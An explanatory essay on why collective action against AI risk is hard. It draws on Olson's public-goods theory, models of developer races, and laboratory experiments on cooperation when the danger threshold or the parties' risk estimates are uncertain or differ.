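# Why collective action on AI risk struggles when the risks are unclear and not shared

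## What makes action on AI risk a collective problem?

The risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the harms that could come from building and using general-purpose AI systems, which write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable systems, but people in nearly every country use them or are affected by them. A careful company or government cannot remove these risks by itself, because a careless one can still cause the harm. Many parties must therefore act to reduce the risks, and each has some reason to wait for the others to act first.

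Researchers sort the dangers in slightly different ways. Five kinds recur in surveys of the field such as Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*:

- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or to help make a biological weapon.
- Accidents are failures that nobody intended, as when OpenAI researchers training the early language model GPT-2 reversed a sign in the code by mistake and woke to a model that wrote the most offensive text it could.
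- Job loss would follow if AI did much of people's paid work more cheaply, though economists disagree about how far new jobs would make up for it.
- Concentration of power means that control over capable AI, with the wealth and influence it brings, ends up with a few firms or governments.
- Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

### Public goods and free riding

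In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. His argument starts from the idea of a public good, which a group cannot feasibly withhold from any of its members once one of them has it. National defence is the usual example. Since members who contribute nothing still benefit, a self-interested member does best to let the others contribute, which economists call free riding. The result is a collective-action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each member does better by leaving it to the others.

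Olson wrote that his argument holds even if the whole group agrees about the goal and how to reach it, so it does not depend on ignorance or disagreement. His best evidence was taxation. Despite the strength of patriotism, no major state in modern history had managed to support itself through voluntary contributions.

Suppose ten countries can each spend one unit of money on making AI safer, and each unit spent returns 0.3 units to every country, including the one that spent it. Each unit then returns 3 in total, but the country that spent it gets back only 0.3.

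| Countries that pay | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

A lone contributor loses 0.7, but if all ten countries contribute, each gains 2. Whatever the other nine do, a country is 0.7 better off not contributing, so if all ten governments consider only their own return, none will contribute and none will gain anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

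The table also shows why group size matters. When four countries pay, each comes out ahead by 0.2. If one withdraws, the other three lose money and will probably stop too, which would leave the country that withdrew with 0, so it stays. David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that his own failure would end the project, but a thousand people cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the passage. Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. He called groups between these two "intermediate" and thought they might or might not succeed. Olson's *collective action* (2008), an article for a dictionary of economics, explains that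 each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, while each of a million gets a millionth.

Olson argued that large groups act when they have selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual member contributes. Examples include taxes backed by law and union membership as a condition of employment. He thought small groups could contribute without such incentives, though he expected even these to stop short of the best amount. Ostrom, a political scientist known for work on how communities manage shared resources, recorded that his argument came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis". That label overstates his claim, as do some critics who have read him as predicting that nobody ever contributes.

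### Who would have to give something up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can contribute to a public good by doing something, as in military service, or by holding back, as with limits on pollution. AI safety calls for both, since somebody has to pay for research and testing, and somebody has to refrain from releasing a system that is not ready.

Developers who act on AI risk give up time, money and perhaps their place in the market. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes preparedness for AI failures as a public good whose benefits spread widely, while the burden falls on the firms that must slow down, limit what they release or pay for emergency capacity they may never use. Governments would give up some freedom to write their own rules, and a government that regulates alone may see companies move to a laxer country. Rival states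 would have to give up part of a military or economic lead without being sure that the other side was doing the same. Voters would have to accept slower or more expensive AI products and give the subject some of their limited political attention. Olson's remark that a participant in a large meeting has little reason to study the question when one voice will hardly change the decision also applies to voters.

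These groups differ enormously in size. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which 64.5% of the "notable" AI models released in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. The parties that would have to hold back are therefore few enough to watch one another, which in Olson's terms gives them a chance of acting together. The beneficiaries number in the billions and are close to a pure example of what Olson calls a latent group. Experts also tend to see responsibility for AI risk as concentrated and vulnerability as spread out. The public would probably have trouble organising pressure on the few, even where most people want it.

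### An early statement of the problem for AI companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) was an early attempt to apply this reasoning to AI developers. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They used "responsible development" to mean testing systems for safety and security, studying their social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that falls short.

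Askell and colleagues observed that in most industries, customer demand for safe products, liability for damage, and regulation give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. They thought all three were weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Competition makes this worse. If finishing first is worth more than finishing second, a firm can improve its expected rank by cutting safety work to move faster. That lowers its rivals' expected rank and gives them reason to cut safety work too. The firms then end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, with more dangerous products. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they mostly avoid this race to the bottom. Askell and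 colleagues attributed that to regulation, liability and market pressure, which in established industries have raised the minimum level of safety a firm needs to be profitable.

Their analysis reduces the choice to two firms that can each cooperate, by developing responsibly, or defect. Let *p* be the probability that a firm gives to its rival cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is rational when

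*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five factors that favour cooperation follow from the inequality:

- high trust, a larger *p*
- shared upside, a larger *a*
- low exposure, a smaller loss at *b*
- low advantage, a smaller gain at *c*
- shared downside, a worse outcome at *d*

Some invented numbers show how the factors interact. With *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting 3*p* + 1, so a firm does better to defect however much it trusts its rival. If a fine for careless releases lowers *c* to 2, defecting is worth only *p* + 1, and a firm does better to cooperate whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. The fine has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to cooperate.

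Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their argument rests on many assumptions. It depends on the first mover having at least a moderate advantage, and they cited research finding that late entrants often do better. It treats cooperation as all or nothing. It also assumes that firms know when they are cutting corners and that rivals can tell whether a promise has been kept, neither of which is safe to assume with AI. The argument considers only a single round of play, which may make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, since firms that meet repeatedly can punish and reward each other. They presented the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios and left open whether an AI race would produce a collective-action problem.

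Later authors mostly accept this diagnosis. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 primer by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, adds that a race is dangerous only if the individual interest in speed conflicts with the common interest in safety; some races may just bring useful systems sooner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also finds free riding within the industry. One developer's carelessness could ruin public trust in all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but each firm keeps everything it saves by neglecting safety and bears only part of that loss. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed papers from AI safety and AI ethics, two often opposed fields, and found that roughly one in seven discussed the idea that racing makes safety a collective-action problem.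 Those papers largely agreed that competition undermines precautions but disagreed about whether anyone could make cooperation credible and enforce it.

### What the parties do not know

In the ten-country example, every government knows that a unit of safety spending returns 0.3. For AI, nobody knows the figure. Uncertainty is a general term that covers both risk and ambiguity. Risk, in the strict sense, means the odds are known, as in a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. Ambiguity means the odds are unknown, as with an urn of 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. People generally prefer to bet on the first urn.

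Bengio and colleagues report solid evidence on some AI harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the evidence on dangers from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They call this an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave their citizens exposed if they wait for proof.

Two further terms come from research on climate change, where *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* distinguishes threshold uncertainty from impact uncertainty. Threshold uncertainty is not knowing how much action is needed to avert a disaster, or where the point of no return lies. Impact uncertainty is not knowing how bad the disaster would be. In AI, threshold uncertainty includes how capable a system must be before people can no longer correct it, and how much testing would be enough. Impact uncertainty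 includes whether a loss of control would mean a costly outage or something permanent.

### Failing to cooperate and failing to make it a priority

A party may care about AI risk and still not act because it expects others to free ride or race ahead. Another may give the risk too little weight to consider cooperating at all. Outsiders see the same inaction in both cases.

Suppose a government believes that each unit of safety spending returns *r* to its own country. If all ten countries pay one unit, it expects to gain 10*r* − 1. If *r* is below 0.1, it expects a loss even from perfect cooperation, and no inspection scheme will persuade it to negotiate. If *r* is between 0.1 and 1, it would gain from a binding agreement but would be tempted to cheat on a voluntary one. It would pay alone only if *r* were above 1. Evidence that raises a government's estimate of *r* from 0.05 to 0.3 is therefore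 very valuable, because it makes that government willing to negotiate. A further rise to 0.6 would not persuade it to act alone, since it would still expect to lose 0.4 by doing so.

Doubting a risk is only one reason to neglect it. A cabinet may accept that the gain from joint action is 2 and still spend its year on a hospital crisis or a war. Political scientists use the word "salience" for how much an issue weighs in a person's vote or an institution's choices. An issue can have very little salience even among people who say, when asked, that it worries them.

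The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener made a similar distinction for catastrophes in general. In the tragedy of the commons, users deplete a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking more. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that societies can learn from experience to organise against this, but that they misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophic risks. Societies get no practice at handling rare disasters. In a lecture of the same title at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Wiener suggested that experts worry about such risks more than the public does, the reverse of the pattern for dangers people have lived through. AI fits this account only partly, because societies can learn from frequent harms such as scams and computer intrusions, but not from an irreversible loss of control.

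Inspection, penalties and shared rules address failed cooperation by changing the payoffs or building trust, whereas addressing neglect requires changing what people believe or attend to. A campaign that convinced all ten governments of the danger would still leave each of them 0.7 better off by not contributing. A well-designed treaty would not fix neglect by a government that has no time to read it. Olson argued that a group must meet the costs of organising, such as bargaining and staff, before it obtains any of the collective good. Governments that treat the subject as minor are unlikely to meet those costs.

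## Does uncertainty about a danger stop people from cooperating?

Even governments and companies that take AI risk seriously have to decide how much to give up to guard against a danger without knowing how large it is or where it begins. Researchers have studied such decisions mostly with climate change in mind. In their experiments, small groups play for real money, and everyone in a group loses money unless the group pays enough to prevent a disaster. Groups usually cope well when they don't know how bad the disaster would be, but much worse when they don't know how much they must pay to prevent it.

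### A known target

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the game that most later work builds on. Six players each started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version, and they knew the figure from the start. A successful group's fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game.

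Each member of a successful group could pay an equal share of €20 and keep €20. A player in a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying was clearly worthwhile at the highest risk, made no difference on average at 50% and wasted money at 10%. None of the ten groups that faced a 10% risk reached the target, and only one of the ten that faced 50% did.

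At 90%, the danger was serious and the target was known, but only five of the ten groups succeeded. The failure of the other five is harder to explain, because each of their members gave up an expected gain of €16. The players could not talk to one another and could only watch what the others paid. Anyone who came to doubt that the rest would pay enough had a reason to stop.

### An unknown threshold

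*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a 2012 experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, let players communicate and tested threshold uncertainty and impact uncertainty separately. Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into forty groups of ten and never mentioned the climate to them.

Each player had €11 to spend on up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each, and kept whatever they did not spend. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. A cheap chip therefore cost the giver €0.10 and returned only €0.05 to them, but brought the group €0.50, which is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. An expensive chip cost more than the €0.50 it brought the group, so contributing one made sense only as protection against the catastrophe, in which every player lost a further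 sum if the group's total fell below a threshold. Each player also had a separate €20, which ensured that nobody lost money overall.

Ten groups played each of four versions:

- Certainty: the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15.
- Impact uncertainty: the threshold was 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.
- Threshold uncertainty: the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200.
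- Both kinds of uncertainty at once.

Before paying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these figures and knew they were not binding. After everyone had paid, a computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown values, with every value in the range equally likely.

The rules imply the following results for each player, leaving aside the €20, if all ten contribute the same number of chips:

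| Chips from each player | Group total | Result if the threshold is 150 | Average result if the threshold is between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −€4.00 | −€4.00 |
| 10 | 100 | €0.00 | €0.00 |
| 15 | 150 | €12.50 | €5.00 |
| 20 | 200 | €10.00 | €10.00 |

When the players know that the threshold is 150, the fear of catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player has good reason to contribute 15 chips as long as the others do. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine give 15 each saves €6 but causes the catastrophe, and ends with €2.75 instead of €12.50.

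When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the group does best by contributing all 200. But a player who holds back their ten expensive chips saves €10 and loses only €0.50 in shared returns. The chance of catastrophe rises by ten percentage points, which costs that player €1.50 on average, so they still come out €8 ahead. If everyone does this, the total falls to 100 and the catastrophe is certain. Holding back the cheap chips as well then adds no further risk.

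Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. A player who goes by averages faces the same choice whether the loss is exactly €15 or anything between €10 and €20. The groups behaved much as this reasoning predicts:

| Version | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
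| Impact uncertainty | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertainty | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Four of the twenty groups with an unknown threshold contributed enough to have any chance of escaping the danger. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. The students still contributed more than the zero that self-interest predicts. About a third gave nothing, and slightly more gave ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

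Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others and then paid about half as much. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two failures under certainty each came from one person who paid far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, 82% paid less than they had pledged, and 75% did so when the loss was unknown too. Questionnaire answers show that these players used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to pay. Most did not propose the safe total of 200 because they thought a lower figure would be more believable.

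These students understood the odds, and their guesses about the threshold averaged close to the true midpoint. Those who disliked risk contributed no more than the others. Most of the students did not regret their choices or feel betrayed. The groups failed because their members understood the game, so explaining the danger more clearly would probably not have helped.

### How much uncertainty is too much

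Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow the range of possible thresholds must be for cooperation to hold. They derived this limit from a single player's choice.

Suppose that the group is about to contribute exactly enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies, and that one player thinks about holding back one expensive chip. Doing so saves the price of the chip, *cB*, and gives up the chip's small return to that player, *b*. It also leaves the group one chip short of safety. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 1/*W*, and with a loss of *X* the average cost to the player is *X*/*W*. Contributing the chip is therefore worthwhile if

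*b* + *X*/*W* ≥ *cB*, which is the same as *W* ≤ *X*/(*cB* − *b*).

With *X* = 15, *cB* = 1 and *b* = 0.05, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the range is narrower than this, full cooperation and contributing nothing are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by departing from either alone. If the range is wider, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with five treatments, each centred on 150 chips and played by ten groups of students. The third column shows a player's average return from the last €1 chip needed for complete safety.

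| Possible thresholds | Width | Return on a €1 chip | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept or exceeded their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same students, so only the middle three rows are new evidence. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the 140–160 treatment, no group avoided it.

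This comparison also answers an objection to the 2012 experiment, where uncertainty raised the price of safety. Complete safety cost each player €6 when the threshold was 150 and all €11 when it could be as high as 200, so the groups might simply have refused to pay that much. Widening the range from 145–155 to 140–160 raises the price only from €6.50 to €7 per player, which hardly explains a collapse in cooperation.

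The limit of 15.8 chips is specific to this game and depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the limit would rise to about 158 chips, and full cooperation would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A party that expects an enormous loss could therefore have reason to cooperate despite wide uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout, so they did not test whether people would behave this way.

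### Ambiguity and early warnings

The students in Magdeburg knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, also tested ambiguity, where players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally made groups less successful, and ambiguity was particularly harmful. Groups did better under uncertainty if members signalled early that they were willing to pay and shared the burden fairly.

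Researchers can sometimes narrow the range of possible thresholds as a danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning restores cooperation. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, in groups of six with $40 per person. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had shrunk to either $84–156 or $108–132.

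The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an unknown one. It was 38% with the wider warning and 61% with the narrower one, which clearly raised contributions in the second half. With only ten groups in each treatment, the difference between 61% and 42% could be due to luck.

Even among the groups given the narrow range, only two in ten paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have protected them completely. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. At $20 per player, that gave them an even chance of catastrophe and an average result of $11 each. Another $2 per player would have guaranteed everyone $18.

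Hurlstone and colleagues point out that uncertainty did less harm in their repeated game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round games, where it cut the chance of escape almost to zero. Repeated play may be part of the reason, since players could see whether others were keeping their word. The range of possible thresholds probably matters too. In both studies, groups with an unknown threshold contributed roughly two-fifths of the total needed for complete safety. That gave them a 42% chance of escape in Hurlstone's game, where the threshold could be as low as zero, but no chance in Barrett and Dannenberg's, where it was at least 100 chips.

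In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell varied the threshold and whether groups knew exactly where it was. They recruited 750 adults online and divided them into groups of five, with 40 tokens per person. All the groups that knew the threshold was 100 tokens, half of their combined total, reached it. When groups knew it was 150, only 64% reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28% contributed at least 150. Uncertainty did not reduce contributions when the range was 50 to 150, so it does not always undermine cooperation.

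Other groups began with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway that the threshold was actually close to 150. They paid much more from then on, but only 28% of the groups with a less precise warning and 36% of those with a very precise one reached 150. This was not a reliable improvement on groups that had faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start, partly because a group that had paid 50 tokens by halfway, which was on course for the old target, could reach 150 only if every player paid the maximum in all five remaining rounds.

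### Paying to find out

Participants in these experiments received warnings for free, but research into a real danger costs money. In two mathematical models from 2026, players can buy the missing knowledge. The models simulate populations in which individuals tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so they show how incentives work but don't measure how people behave.

Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, name disruptive technologies such as AI among the problems with this structure. In their model, eight players each decide whether to contribute a tenth of their money, and the group needs an unknown number of contributors to avoid failure. If every number from zero to eight is equally likely, each contribution has a one-in-nine chance of being decisive. Contributing is then worthwhile only if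 the chance of loss after failure is above 90%.

More groups succeed at nearly every level of risk when learning the threshold costs a tenth as much as contributing, but fewer succeed when it costs as much as contributing. If buyers share what they learn with the group, cooperation becomes established at lower levels of risk, but others can free ride on the purchase. At low risk, the buyers end up poorer than those who use their information. False reports about the threshold also do damage, especially if they come from the best-connected members of a network, but they spread less where more people have paid to learn the true threshold.

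*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which players don't know how likely failure is to lead to disaster. Some players pay to learn this probability and contribute only if it exceeds the level they tolerate. These players raise cooperation when learning the probability costs little and their tolerance is low. If their tolerance is high, they often learn that the danger is acceptable to them and contribute nothing, and cooperation falls below what it would have been without them.

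AI developers face a similar decision when they pay for safety tests. A company that publishes its results also informs its competitors, who paid nothing. Reassuring results could weaken cooperation among parties that had shown restraint mainly because they did not know how large the danger was.

### When uncertainty does less harm or even helps

The laboratory results did not carry over to a fishing game that Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran with 256 Colombian fishers, who manage a shared stock for a living. The fishers caught less when the stock had a threshold below which it would suffer, and less still when there was only a risk of one. Cooperation did not break down, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect it would. They concluded that telling people about the uncertainty matters more for policy than estimating exactly where a tipping point lies.

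Uncertainty about timing has different effects. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) had 246 people play Milinski's game, most of them without knowing when it would end. The two uncertain versions both lasted ten rounds on average, but one could end from the eighth round and the other from the sixth. Players who did not know when the game would end contributed earlier than those who did, and responded more to what others had contributed. When their groups succeeded, they reached the target by about the eighth round on average. But contributions became more unequal, and fewer groups succeeded when the end was most uncertain. Not knowing when AI systems will become dangerous might likewise encourage parties to start early, without ensuring that they do enough.

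Another argument is that uncertainty can make agreement easier. In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young wrote about international negotiations behind a "veil of uncertainty", a phrase that the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan had used for constitutional rules. Negotiators who cannot tell how a rule will affect their own side have reason to choose one that is fair to everybody, because they could end up in anybody's position.

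Suppose two countries are discussing a limit on a new technology. The limit would leave whichever country takes the lead 4 units worse off and the other 10 units better off. If each thinks it has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 3 units from the limit, and both should sign. Once one of them has pulled ahead, it expects to lose 4 units and will refuse unless the other compensates it.

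*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, published in 1998 by the economists Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin, models three countries that start out alike and later learn which of them gain most from reducing pollution. The countries do better on average if they negotiate before they find out, since a country that learns it will gain little has reason to stay out of an agreement. The economist Charles Kolstad examined the same idea in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* in 2005. Two years later he analysed uncertainty that affects every country alike, such as not knowing how harmful a pollutant is, and found that this uncertainty alone reduced the number of countries willing to sign.

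These findings are compatible with the experiments because they concern a different kind of uncertainty. Behind the veil, people don't know who will win and who will lose. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's Magdeburg experiments were all in the same position and were uncertain only about where the threshold was.

Parties can find it easier to agree when they don't know how an agreement would affect each of them. For AI, this uncertainty is probably smallest where it would help most. The leading companies know that they lead, as do the United States and China, and they can see what they would lose from a limit on the most capable systems. It is less clear who would suffer from an accident or from misuse by a third party, so agreements about those dangers may be easier to reach, especially before several incidents have shown who is most exposed.

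### How well the experiments fit AI

Barrett and Dannenberg argued that their results apply to any dangerous threshold, because they had not told the students that the game was about the climate. AI differs from the game in several ways, most of which make cooperation harder.

AI has no agreed danger point. Climate researchers can study past changes in the polar ice sheets, which suggest a threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. AI researchers have no past loss of control to study and no single quantity for measuring a threshold, and they disagree about whether one exists. Their situation is closer to ambiguity than to a known range, and Dannenberg and colleagues found ambiguity the most damaging condition. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news organisation, that countries will have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold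 falls almost to zero, which he considered impossible for the climate. Reducing uncertainty that far seems even harder for AI, where the danger point may shift as developers improve both their systems and their safeguards.

The players are also unequal. In an experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, software made three of six players pay the maximum in the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. The three who had paid nothing were left richer, but they went on to contribute much less than the poorer players. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players starting sums from €20 to €60 and found that the effort was divided unjustly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise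 reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. With AI, poorer countries can do little to make up for a rich developer that refuses to hold back.

In the games, other players can make up for someone who contributes nothing. If one of ten students contributes no chips towards a threshold of 150, the other nine can still reach it with about 17 each. But if a single developer can release a system that causes a catastrophe, its competitors cannot prevent that by holding back their own systems. Even the encouraging results with a known threshold may therefore be too optimistic for some AI risks.

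The main difference in AI's favour is that the parties interact repeatedly, since companies release new models several times a year and governments meet regularly. In the online experiment of Hurlstone and colleagues, pledges made halfway through were a good guide to what groups eventually paid, while those made at the start were not. Parties to an AI agreement would probably benefit from renewing their pledges as evidence arrives. Repetition helps much less against a mistake that nobody can reverse, because there may be no later round in which to punish it.

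Most participants were students playing for about €10 to €40, often with only ten groups in each treatment. The online adults also struggled with a high, uncertain threshold, which suggests the problem is not limited to students. The Colombian fishers, however, did better than the theory predicted. None of these people had to answer to voters or shareholders, and none had a rival who might use their restraint to gain a military advantage.

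Parties that cannot find the true danger point could agree on their own limit, as companies do with capability thresholds, the test results at which they promise stricter safeguards. An agreed limit gives everyone a target, but crossing it does not trigger the catastrophe, so fear alone will not make anyone comply. Barrett and Dannenberg thought that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because a political choice would not be credible. They recommended adding a penalty that does not depend on nature, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, imposed on countries that did not join.

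## What happens when each party believes in a different risk?

Barrett and Dannenberg gave all the students in their Magdeburg experiment the same facts about the danger. Companies and governments have to estimate the danger of AI for themselves, and their estimates differ widely. Even a party that trusts its own estimate has to work out what its rival believes, because holding back does little good if the rival sees no reason to do the same.

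### Two parties, two estimates

Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each pause work on a dangerous system or race to finish it. If either of them races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A developer's average payoffs are:

| Choices | Payoff | If *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 − *p* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
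| It races, its rival pauses | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.5(1 − *p*) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If the rival pauses, a party does better by racing when *p* is below 1/3 and by pausing when *p* is above it. If the rival races, the party always does better by racing too, because the danger exists either way and pausing only halves its reward if all goes well. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 1/3 and a coordination game when *p* is above it.

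Now suppose A believes that *p* is 0.5 and B believes it is 0.1, and each knows the other's estimate. B does better by racing, whatever A does. A knows this and would get 0.25 by pausing and 0.5 by racing, so it races too, even though it expects an even chance of disaster. Making A more worried would not help, because even at *p* = 0.9 it would get 0.1 by racing and 0.05 by pausing. The less worried party determines the outcome, even though both would be better off, by their own estimates, if they could make a binding agreement to pause.

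If both developers believe that *p* is 0.5, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other to pause. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability *q* expects 0.25 + 0.75*q* from pausing and 0.5 + 0.25*q* from racing, so it pauses only if *q* is above 50%. More worried developers need less trust, but they still need some. For other values of *p*, *q* must be above (1 − *p*)/(2*p*), which is 75% at *p* = 0.4 and 12.5% at *p* = 0.8.

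Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in the coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

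### Beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Suppose A and B both put the danger at 0.5, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 0.1. Each then thinks the other is at least 60% likely to race, so both race even though they agree about the danger.

Telling each party the other's estimate might not be enough. A may know that B is worried but suspect that B thinks A is not. A would then expect B to race, so A would have to race too. The same doubt can recur one level higher. It disappears only when the estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

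In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a puzzle called the electronic mail game to show how much a small gap in this chain can matter. To adapt his argument to the race, suppose the danger is usually 0.1 but occasionally 0.5, and only A learns which. If it is 0.5, A's computer automatically emails B's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost, which happens to one message in ten.

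If B receives nothing, the danger is probably low and A is probably racing, so B races. If A has sent a message and had no reply, either that message or B's reply was lost. The chance that A's message was lost is slightly more than half, about 53%, because B could only have replied if the message had arrived. A therefore thinks B has probably heard nothing and is racing. A would pause only if it thought B was more likely than not to pause, so it races. If B has received one message but no answer to its reply, it reasons about A in the same way. The same reasoning applies after each further message, so both race however many messages get through.

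Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that people would act like this after receiving many messages. The result also depends on the stakes. If the higher danger were 0.8, each side would need only 12.5% confidence in the other, and a single message could be enough.

Small errors in the estimates can do similar damage. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with what they called global games, in which each player privately gets a slightly inaccurate estimate of the stakes. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method to currency crises in 1998.

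In the race, a developer that puts the danger below 1/3 will race whatever its rival does. A developer whose estimate is just above 1/3 would pause only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. It can't be that certain, because its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower than its own as higher, and may well be below 1/3. So it races, which gives developers with slightly higher estimates the same reason to race. This reasoning extends to higher and higher estimates until it reaches 0.5, where a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough to justify pausing.

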